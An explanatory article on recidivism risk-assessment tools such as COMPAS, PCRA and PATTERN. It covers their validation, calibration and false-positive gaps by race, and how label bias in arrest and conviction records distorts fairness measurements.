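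The court upheld his sentence but limited how judges may use COMPAS. Judges may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely serve a sentence in the community. Any presentence report that includes a score must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that no study has validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, that some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority defendants as high risk, and that the tool needs constant monitoring as populations change.

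A validation study compares the risk scores a tool gave people with what those people did next, so it requires scores, which the New York and Wisconsin court datasets lack.

### Wisconsin's missing validation

Six months before the ruling, Wisconsin changed the group of people with whom COMPAS compares each person. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections announced in a staff notice, *COMPAS Wisconsin norming* (2016), that the main adult assessment would use 76,776 Wisconsin assessments as its norm group instead of the company's group, which came from six other states. An earlier draft report, *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, had compared about 21,000 of the state's assessments with the company's group.

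Norming converts a raw score into a rank by comparing it with the scores of a norm group. A man who scores higher than 75% of the men in the group, for example, gets an 8 out of 10. Norming is not validation, because the ranks do not show how many people with an 8 go on to reoffend. According to the notice, a larger and more recent sample increases the tool's validity, but establishing that requires data on outcomes, no matter how many assessments the sample includes.

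The state does not appear to have published a validation since. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *Becky Young Recidivism Reduction Annual Report* (2025) counts 29,181 COMPAS assessments in the year to June 2025 and lists about $1.2 million in spending on the company's software. It also reports that police rearrested 53% of people within three years of their release from prison, but it does not break this figure down by COMPAS level. The department therefore has the scores and outcomes needed for a validation.

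According to the Council of State Governments Justice Center's *Validation of the Wisconsin Department of Corrections Risk Assessment Instrument*, Wisconsin commissioned that study to test an earlier tool that nobody had validated since 1984. Other places have tested COMPAS on their own populations. New York State DCJS's *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Needs Assessment Study* found an area under the curve of 0.71 for people on probation. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* analyses four years of records from a New Mexico jail.

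*Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, may be the closest thing to an outside check in Wisconsin. Loudermilk Bhatia obtained records, including COMPAS levels, for everyone admitted to the state's adult prisons in 2019 and followed these people until June 2023. Those with higher levels were more likely to return to prison after release.

This is weak evidence that COMPAS predicts crime, because the score can affect the outcome. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections uses COMPAS levels to decide how closely to supervise people after release and how to respond when they break the rules. In most years since 2000, more people returned to prison within three years than received a new conviction, so some must have returned without one. A high score could therefore contribute to someone's return to prison even if it were unrelated to their behaviour.

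### The federal supervision tool

Federal probation officers use a different tool, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), to decide how much supervision and help people need after a conviction. It has 15 items and a maximum of 18 points. Up to nine points come from criminal history, which in this tool includes age, and the rest come from employment and education, social networks, substance abuse and attitudes.

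Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, tested whether PCRA scores mean the same thing for Black and white people. They started with 150,614 people whom officers had assessed between 2010 and 2013. Removing people who had less than a year of follow-up, had missing answers, or were neither Black nor non-Hispanic white left 48,475. They then matched each Black person to a white person of the same age, sex and offence type where possible. The paper's abstract gives the sample as 34,794 people, but the analyses use 33,074, half of them Black and half white.

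The table shows the share of each group with a new arrest. The follow-up averaged almost three years but varied from person to person.

| PCRA category | Any arrest, Black | Any arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

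The rates in each category are close, so the tool is roughly calibrated by race. Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that the tool shows little evidence of bias. They emphasise violent arrests because, they argue, police have less discretion over these than over, say, drug arrests.

Their conclusion depends partly on the significance threshold they chose and the type of arrest they considered. They required a p-value below 0.001, instead of the usual 0.05, to discount trivial differences in such a large sample. By that standard, race did not significantly improve predictions of arrest for any offense once the score was known. It would have by the usual standard, but the difference was small, with the odds of arrest 8% lower for white people than for Black people with the same score. For violent offenses, the odds of arrest were 17% lower, and race significantly improved predictions even by the stricter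 standard.

The other choice was matching, which isolates race from age, sex and offence, but probation officers supervise an unmatched population. In the full group of 48,475, the odds of any arrest were 19% lower for white people than for Black people with the same score, and the odds of a violent arrest were 26% lower. The scores therefore overstated white people's risk relative to Black people's. The difference is in the same direction in the corrected Broward file, where higher-risk labels were wrong more often for white defendants.

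### Why average scores differed

Black people in the matched sample scored 7.4 points on average and white people 6.2, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34). In the full group, the difference was 1.9 points (d = 0.56). Matching on age hides part of the difference because the PCRA gives young people up to two extra points, and Black people under federal supervision tend to be younger.

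Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference in the matched sample and 73% in the full group. Employment and education accounted for most of the rest (28% in the matched sample). Substance abuse, social networks and attitudes contributed little. One item, the number of prior arrests, accounted for about 0.32 of the 1.14 points, as much as the whole employment and education section.

Skeem and Lowenkamp reject some legal scholars' claim that criminal history is a proxy for race, because criminal history predicts violent arrests much better than race does. Under the statistical definition they use, it would be a proxy only if race were the stronger predictor. This answers the charge that the tool uses criminal history merely to stand in for race, but it does not show whether a longer arrest record reflects more crime or more policing. Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that researchers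 dispute how much each contributes.

Agencies could narrow the difference in scores by giving criminal history less weight, but criminal history is also the strongest predictor in the tool. Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest giving more weight to other factors that differ less by race, and say that nobody yet knows how well this would work.

### The error rates behind the averages

The PCRA study does not report false positive rates, but its figures allow a rough estimate if we assume that each group's scores follow a bell curve with the published average and spread. For this estimate, we count scores of 10 or more (the moderate and high categories) as high-risk.

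| Matched sample, reconstructed | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 26% | 17% |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 51% |
| False positive rate | 18% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 56% | 64% |

The reconstruction is probably close, because the new-arrest rates it implies, about 31% for Black people and 24% for white people, match the published rates. A high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups, but among people with no new arrest, Black people were about seven percentage points more likely than white people to be labeled high-risk. In the full group, this gap would be roughly 11 points if the arrest rate in each category stayed the same.

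These findings repeat both sides of the COMPAS dispute in a tool that its evaluators consider essentially free of predictive bias. The gap is smaller than the 21 points in Broward, partly because the groups' base rates are closer and partly because this cutoff labels fewer people high risk. A wrong high-risk label from the PCRA also has different consequences, leading to closer supervision and more services rather than detention before trial. But closer supervision comes with more conditions, and a judge can send someone who breaks them back to prison. Lowenkamp advises against using the tool for sentencing or release decisions without further research.

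### What 7,000 people would have shown

Only some of these findings could have come from a sample the size of the Broward file. The table gives the chance that each published difference, if it is the true difference, would be significant at the 5% level in a study of 7,000 people split about equally between the groups.

| Finding | Chance of detection with 7,000 people |
|---|---|
| Higher average scores for Black people | Almost certain |
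| Gap of seven points in false positive rates | Almost certain |
| Less accurate ranking of Black people's risk of any arrest (area under the curve of 0.71, compared with 0.74) | 54% |
| Different violent arrest rates at the same score, matched sample | 47% |
| Different rates of any arrest at the same score, matched sample | 28% |
| Different rates of any arrest at the same score, full group | 93% |

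Large samples matter most here for testing calibration. A study of 7,000 people could easily miss a difference in calibration as large as those in the matched sample. Differences in error rates between Black and white people are larger, so they are easier to detect.

Even 33,074 people are too few for some comparisons. In the high category, 62% of Black people and 66% of white people had a new arrest. By the same reconstruction, that category contains about 940 Black and 530 white people, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance. A sample of 7,000 would have about 310 people in the category and could reliably detect only differences of about 16 points or more. The study also has no results for Hispanic, Asian or Native American people, because Skeem and Lowenkamp left out 17,238 people who were not recorded as Black or non-Hispanic white. That group is more than twice the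 size of the whole Broward file.

### PATTERN and release from federal prison

The federal prison system has its own risk tool, PATTERN, which the Justice Department introduced in 2019 under the First Step Act of 2018. Prisoners can earn time credits by completing programmes, but generally only those whom PATTERN rates minimum or low risk can use the credits to leave prison earlier. An error can therefore keep someone in prison months longer, so gaps in error rates between groups matter more for PATTERN than for the PCRA.

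The department developed PATTERN from the records of more than 200,000 people released between 2009 and 2015, with separate scales for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. A review it published in December 2021 found that the general scales over-predicted reoffending by many Black, Hispanic and Asian people compared with white people, while the violent scales under-predicted it for some minority groups. In 2022 the department changed the cutoffs between risk categories, partly to reduce racial disparities.

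A sample of 7,000 would have been too small for most of these comparisons. Women make up about 7% of federal prisoners, so a random sample that size would include roughly 500 women, perhaps 15 of them Native American. Changing the cutoffs can make more Black and Hispanic prisoners eligible for early release, but it doesn't change the scores, so racial groups with the same score can still reoffend at different rates.

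### Why validations rarely report error gaps

Researchers who validate risk tools mostly report how well the scores rank people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2022 review of nine sentencing tools in which the area under the curve ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. Very few validation studies report formal measures of calibration, and few compare accuracy by race. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 53 American studies in which only three allowed readers to compare accuracy between racial groups.

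One reason is that a false positive rate requires a cutoff and the area under the curve does not. A tool with four categories has three possible cutoffs, and an agency that uses the categories to decide how often officers meet people may have no single decision that counts as a positive. The area under the curve is also easier to compare between places with different base rates, but it can conceal a gap in false positive rates. In the PCRA study it was 0.71 for Black people and 0.74 for white people, although one group's false positive rate was more than 50 percent higher than the other's.

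Skeem and Lowenkamp follow standards that psychologists developed for educational and employment tests. Under those standards, a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups, so calibration is the main test of fairness and a difference in average scores is not bias in itself. They treat the social effects of such a difference as a separate, moral question. This distinction is useful, but it leaves out the error rates that were central to ProPublica's case against COMPAS.

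The law gives agencies little reason to test for more than calibration. The First Step Act directs the Justice Department to look for disparities in reoffending among prisoners with similar classifications, which is a test of calibration. In *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that under Supreme Court precedent, a disproportionate effect on one race is relevant to discrimination but does not prove it. They also find that some states, such as California, have passed laws on how to measure a tool's fairness between groups, so a legislature could require agencies to publish error rates.

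### Who can check the scores

The agencies that use a tool usually control the records needed to test it. The office that runs federal probation developed the PCRA, and Lowenkamp worked there when he co-wrote the study. The arrest records came from law enforcement databases. The office's involvement does not make the results wrong, and the paper reports several that are less favourable to the tool. But outsiders would need the office's cooperation to repeat the analysis or to calculate the error rates the paper omits.

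Private companies make most of the tools that state governments use, according to Nguyen and colleagues, and outside experts may need a judge's order to examine one. In *Flores v. Stanford*, a 2021 federal case in New York, the owners of COMPAS imposed strict confidentiality terms on the expert witness, Cynthia Rudin, whose team had earlier tried to reconstruct the tool from public data. Under such terms, an expert may learn how the formula works but be unable to tell other researchers.

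Defendants can check only part of a risk assessment. In State v. Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin noted that Loomis's COMPAS report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, which he could correct if they were wrong. He could not find out how much each answer added to his score. His report also could not show how often COMPAS wrongly rated people like him as high risk, because measuring that requires records of many other people.

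Outsiders sometimes get access to documents and data about these tools. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained Wisconsin's norming documents through a public records request, and Loudermilk Bhatia got individual records by applying to the state's research office. Virginia's pretrial data, which include scores from a tool in use, are already public.

Auditing a risk tool's error rates does not require its secret formula. Wisconsin could publish a table showing, for each COMPAS score from 1 to 10, how many people of each race and sex it assessed and how many of them had a new arrest or conviction within two years of being free. Anyone could then calculate the scores' calibration and the gaps in error rates between groups at every cutoff, without seeing names. The state would have to combine or withhold the smallest groups to protect privacy.

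## Arrest and conviction records as a measure of crime

If Wisconsin published such a table, anyone could calculate how often COMPAS wrongly predicted an arrest or conviction, but not how often it wrongly predicted a crime, because many crimes never lead to an arrest and police sometimes arrest the wrong person. These errors would distort comparisons between racial groups less if police caught the same share of offenders in each group. If they don't, the data have label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the behaviour it stands for.

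### Equal offending, unequal arrests

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically. In each group, 400 people reoffend within two years and 600 do not. A tool labels 260 of the reoffenders and 150 of the others high risk, so its true error rates are the same for both groups. Police arrest 60% of group A's reoffenders but 30% of group B's, regardless of label, and never arrest an innocent person.

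| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 240 | 120 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 156 | 78 |
| No new arrest | 760 | 880 |
| of these, labelled high risk | 254 | 332 |
| True false positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Measured false positive rate | 33.4% | 37.7% |
| True positive predictive value | 63% | 63% |
| Measured positive predictive value | 38% | 19% |

Many of the measured false positives are people the tool labelled correctly but police did not catch. There are 104 of them in group A and 182 in group B, so the tool appears unfair to group B, the group police arrest less. To equalise the measured predictive values, a developer would have to raise group A's scores or lower group B's. People who behave the same way would then get different scores.

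The measured gap in false positive rates is 4.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 8.9, which includes the true gap of zero. With 100,000 people in each group and the same proportions, the measured gap is still 4.3 points, but the interval narrows to between 3.8 and 4.8 and excludes the true gap.

### Arrests for violent crime

The direction of label bias depends on the offence. Police find many drug offences by searching for them, so drug arrests depend heavily on where police search. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites figures showing that Black people account for 29% of drug arrests but only an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users. Researchers such as Skeem and Lowenkamp therefore put more weight on arrests for violent crime, where police have less discretion.

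*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tests whether arrests for violent crime are a fair measure of violent offending. It uses the National Incident-Based Reporting System, in which police agencies send the FBI details of each incident they know about, whether or not they made an arrest. The study covers about 3.5 million incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white.

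| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

For every type of offence, police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders. The gap was wide for robbery and assault and narrow for murder and rape. Every 100 robbery arrests of white offenders correspond to about 280 reported robberies, compared with about 530 for Black offenders. Robbery arrests therefore understate Black offending relative to white offending, whereas drug arrests probably overstate it. An outcome that counts any new arrest contains both biases.

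Much of the difference comes from where offences happen. In Tennessee, the arrest rate for simple assault was 20 percentage points higher for white offenders than for Black offenders, yet the two groups had similar rates within both Memphis and Nashville. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of cases, compared with 54% in the Nashville area. Memphis had half of the state's incidents with Black offenders but only 5% of those with white offenders. A dataset that pools many jurisdictions can therefore have a label bias that a single city's records lack. Researchers can at least use the county codes in the Wisconsin dataset to compare people within the same county.

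Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders, though the data cannot show which is right. Police may put less effort into solving less serious violent crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them.

When the researchers adjusted for the victim, the weapon, the police agency and other details, the odds of arrest for robbery were still about 27% higher for white offenders. For assault, the difference was only 3% or 4%. But these estimates changed depending on which incidents were included, and some reversed direction. They conclude that no single figure from such a model measures the effect of race. They also cite an earlier study of crimes that Black and white people committed together, in which police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offender.

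The study also covers only crimes that police know about, and some agencies may not report incidents that end without an arrest. It gives arrest rates per incident, whereas recidivism studies count people. Someone who commits five aggravated assaults gives police five chances to make an arrest. If each chance is independent, police would arrest 99% of white offenders and 94% of Black offenders with five assaults at least once, a gap of about five points, compared with 18 points for people who reoffend only once.

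### Court records, race and judges' discretion

Bao and colleagues argue that faults like these affect almost every part of a risk assessment dataset. For example, courts worry that a defendant will flee, but the records show only that the person missed a hearing, often because of work, transport or a scheduling problem. In the Broward file, ProPublica counted arrests for up to two years after the COMPAS assessment, even if the case had already closed, but a pretrial score is supposed to cover only the time before the case ends.

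Race is also less certain than a column of data suggests, because an official usually records it. Bao and colleagues cite a study that found officers' entries inconsistent for everyone except people designated as Black. In Wisconsin, about one defendant in 20 had conflicting entries. If a share *a* of the people recorded in one group belong to the other, and a share *b* the reverse, mistakes unrelated to the tool's errors shrink the measured gap:

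Measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

If race is recorded wrongly for 5% of each group, a true gap of three points appears as 2.7, however many people the dataset includes. The mistakes could also widen the measured gap if, for example, officials are more likely to record someone as Black when that person has a long criminal record.

Criminal histories have the same problem as outcomes because they record earlier arrests and convictions. Bao and colleagues quote Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans, who said that three past arrests suggested serious trouble if a man was white, but if he was Black, they suggested only that he lived in the city. When the same policing produces both the criminal history and the new arrest, the history will predict the arrest well. High accuracy on a test set is therefore weak evidence that a tool predicts behaviour.

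Even a tool with perfect data might not produce fair decisions, because officials choose what to do with its scores. Bao and colleagues cite research in which the predicted chance of rearrest for people called "high-risk" ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. They also cite studies suggesting that judges depart from a tool's recommendation more often for Black defendants. In Cook County, Illinois, officials used the Public Safety Assessment's highest score to recommend detention, although the tool's guidelines rule this out. A dataset with only scores and arrests does not show how officials label or use the scores.

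### Whether the field should have benchmarks

Bao and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop using criminal justice data as a generic test of fairness methods, and they question whether any benchmark for this field could be beneficial and ethical. One of their reasons is that computer scientists sometimes have less than a week to answer reviewers, so they add an experiment on whatever dataset is free and familiar. One of Bao's co-authors had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would prefer, because the dataset coded it as "positive". Bao and colleagues would rather reviewers ask for a well-designed simulation when a study does not need real court data. They still support work on real records by people who understand the courts, ideally together with criminal justice researchers.

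Ash and colleagues cite this critique and accept much of it. They write that convictions do not faithfully represent criminality, and they describe their recidivism columns as variables they defined, not as ground truth. They still favour open access because they think no dataset could avoid such flaws. They hope people will use their dataset to benchmark fairness algorithms, a use Bao and colleagues oppose.

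The continued use of the uncorrected Broward file supports Bao and colleagues. Simulations are only a partial alternative because a simulated court has whatever label bias its designer gives it. Fogliato and colleagues needed real records, covering about 100,000 robberies, to find that arrest rates for robbery were almost twice as high for white offenders.

The argument for open records is strongest when the records include something to compare the outcome with. The police data do, because they cover incidents with no arrest. The Wisconsin dataset has only cases that ended in conviction, so researchers cannot use it alone to estimate what share of offenders the courts convict. They can still look for indirect signs, such as the wide error gap in traffic cases, which is a good reason to publish the dataset. But ranking fairness methods on it does not show how fairly they would treat people,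 because a method that narrows the gap in predicting convictions could widen the gap in predicting crimes.

### Estimating what the records miss

One remedy is sensitivity analysis, in which researchers recalculate a result under different assumptions about the label bias. The table below shows such an analysis of the Broward file, with Barenstein's correction. The analysis assumes that police never arrest people who did not reoffend, and that COMPAS rated the reoffenders police missed the same way as those they caught.

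| Share of reoffenders police arrest | True reoffending rate, Black and white | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of both groups | 43% and 30% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 21.4 points |
| 80% of both groups | 54% and 38% | 38.6% | 20.1% | 18.5 points |
| 80% of Black, 60% of white | 54% and 50% | 38.6% | 12.2% | 26.4 points |
| 60% of Black, 80% of white | 71% and 38% | 17.7% | 20.1% | −2.4 points |

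In the second row, for example, the 1,344 Black defendants with a new arrest imply another 336 who reoffended without one. COMPAS would have rated about 242 of those 336 higher risk, so 242 of the 805 apparent false positives would have been correct predictions. ProPublica's gap is too small if police catch Black reoffenders more often than white ones, and too large if they catch them less often. In the latter case the true gap could even be reversed, although the last row requires an implausibly high reoffending rate among Black defendants.

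Researchers could not tell which row is right even if the Broward file were a hundred times larger. Bao and colleagues warn that there is no ground truth for setting the assumptions. They also cite work showing that enforcing fairness on biased labels can reduce both accuracy and fairness, measured against the true labels.

Asking people about their own offending could help narrow the range. Bao and colleagues cite research in which self-reports made measures of violence and crime more accurate. If 300 people in each group admitted a new offence, researchers could estimate, to within about six percentage points, the share of them whom police had arrested. That is precise enough to distinguish 60% from 80%, so researchers could use a modest survey to correct a much larger set of records. But interviews are expensive, some people refuse or drop out, and others hide what they did. If one group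 is more willing to admit offences than the other, the survey will also have label bias.

Researchers can also use a narrower outcome, such as violent arrests, and leave out drug and traffic offences. Large datasets are most useful here, because violent arrests are rare and a small file has too few of them. But the chance of arrest also differs among violent offences. Suppose two white people each have a 20% chance of committing one violent offence that police learn about, a rape for the first person and an aggravated assault for the second. At the arrest rates above, their chances of a new violent arrest are about 5% and 12%. A tool trained on violent arrests would score the first person's risk at less than half the second's. Fogliato and colleagues warn that such tools may severely underestimate reoffending by sex offenders.

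Changing the inputs may also help. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes an argument by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel that someone who lives in a heavily policed area may be more likely to be rearrested than someone who doesn't, but less likely to commit a crime. In that case, a developer should leave neighbourhood out of the model, even though including it makes predictions of arrest more accurate. This complicates Li and colleagues' finding that neighbourhood data narrowed the error gaps in Wisconsin, because those gaps were measured using recorded offences.

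### Recent studies of the Broward data

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* bases a legal argument on label bias. It responds to critics of fairness constraints, who say that making a model treat groups more equally makes it less accurate and so leads to more crime. The article argues that accuracy here only means agreement with arrest records. If the records are biased, a model that agrees with them less may be no worse at predicting crime. The article also argues that a larger sample would not solve the problem. Both points are sound, but its evidence from COMPAS is weaker.

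The article estimates that Black people receive risk scores 12% to 19% higher than otherwise similar people. It describes these people as similar in criminal history, but its list of variables includes no measure of criminal history. It also trains a model on the COMPAS data and finds that the model amplifies racial bias. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk by COMPAS, and 2.66 times as likely to be rated high risk by the model. But the model learned to reproduce COMPAS scores, not to predict arrests, so the increase does not show that it amplified a bias in arrests.

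A cutoff can produce such an increase by itself. Suppose COMPAS rates 60% of people with long records high risk and 30% of people with short ones. If 50% of group A and 20% of group B have long records, COMPAS rates 45% of group A and 36% of group B high risk. A model that labels people high risk when their chance of a high score is above 50% will label everyone with a long record and nobody else. It therefore labels 50% of group A and 20% of group B high risk, which doubles the ratio between the groups from 1.25 to 2.5.

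The article tests two fairness constraints on 1,244 people, using outcomes from the corrected Broward file. One requires an equal share of each group to be labelled high risk, and the other requires equal error rates across groups. The article calls a reoffender labelled low risk a "false positive", so the table lists its counts under the usual definition instead.

| Model | False positive rate, Black | False positive rate, others | False negative rate, Black | False negative rate, others |
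|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the equal-shares constraint | 18% | 6% | 41% | 69% |
| After it | 1% | 0.2% | 95% | 96% |
| Before the equal-errors constraint | 27% | 10% | 24% | 50% |
| After it | 8% | 3% | 51% | 72% |

The first constraint achieved equality by labelling almost nobody high risk, only 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others. The winning teams in the Georgia contest did much the same by capping their forecasts. This approach would have no drawback only if arrests were almost useless as evidence of reoffending, which is a much stronger claim than that they are biased.

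The second constraint gives the article better support because it made the predictions fairer with little loss of accuracy, even when judged by arrest records. It reduced the gap in false positive rates from about 17 percentage points to five, while the share of correct predictions fell by less than half a point for Black people and by one point for others. However, the model missed about twice as many Black reoffenders as before.

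The article also assumes that correcting for label bias would lower estimates of Black people's risk. That is plausible for drug offences, but the article says the real aim is to predict violent crime. For robbery and assault, the arrest rates that Fogliato and colleagues found suggest that the correction would raise those estimates.

*Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (Han, Greenewald and Shah, 2025) uses ProPublica's Broward data to study how long people stay free of arrest after release. The study follows 8,690 Black and white defendants until a new arrest, a return to custody for another reason or the end of the records. This avoids the uneven cutoff that Barenstein found. Within each COMPAS risk category, it compares the two groups' arrests over time, then shuffles the race labels 2,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce.

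| COMPAS category | Rearrested, Black | Rearrested, white | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 492 of 2,179 (23%) | 409 of 2,362 (17%) | 0.0005 |
| Medium | 547 of 1,538 (36%) | 252 of 799 (32%) | 0.41 |
| High | 563 of 1,416 (40%) | 147 of 396 (37%) | 0.66 |

Among people rated low risk, Black defendants were rearrested sooner and more often, and the difference became statistically significant after about nine months. The difference persisted when the researchers compared people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale. After they adjusted for demographics and charges, the rate of rearrest over time was still 25% higher for Black defendants.

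Han and colleagues suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and support after release could explain the difference, and acknowledge that differences in enforcement may contribute. Their data cannot separate these explanations. If Black and white defendants rated low risk reoffended equally often, police would need to catch Black reoffenders only about 1.3 times as often as white ones to produce the whole difference.

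The results for the other categories are less informative than they look. The study had only 396 white defendants rated high risk, so it could reliably detect a gap in that category of about eight points or more, which is wider than the five-point gap among people rated low risk. More defendants would show whether the higher categories have a similar gap in arrests, but researchers would need another source, such as self-reports, to find out whether it reflects behaviour or policing.
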